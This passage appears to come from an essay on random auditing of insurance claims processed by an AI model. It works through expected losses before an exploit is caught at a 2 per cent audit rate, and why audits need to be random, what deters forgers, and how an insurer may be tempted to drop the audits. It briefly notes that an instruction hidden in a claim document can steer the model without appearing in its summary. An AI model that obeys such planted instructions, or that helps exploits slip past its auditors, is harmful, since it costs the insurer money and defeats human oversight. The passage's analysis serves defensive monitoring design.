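Rarely used exploits take much longer to find but lose less money each day, so the average total loss before detection is the same. If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being audited, an auditor who always recognises the exploit will find it after 50 exploited claims on average, for a loss of $25,000, whether claimants use it once a day or 100 times. There is a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 149 exploited claims, which would limit the loss to about $75,000. If the auditor recognises it only 20 per cent of the time, the average loss before detection rises to $125,000.

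Auditors have to sample claims at random, because an insurer that checks only suspicious claims learns nothing about the rest. They should also see the original documents, since an instruction hidden in a document won't appear in the model's summary of it.

An audit rate of 2 per cent is better at revealing an exploit than at deterring its use. A forger who expects to gain $500 and has a 2 per cent chance of being caught will profit on average unless getting caught costs more than $24,500. Heavier penalties or more frequent audits could change that. But if they worked, the auditors might find nothing for months, and the insurer would be tempted to save money by stopping the audits. Braverman and Garg's institution is similarly tempted to abandon its random rule once people stop gaming it.
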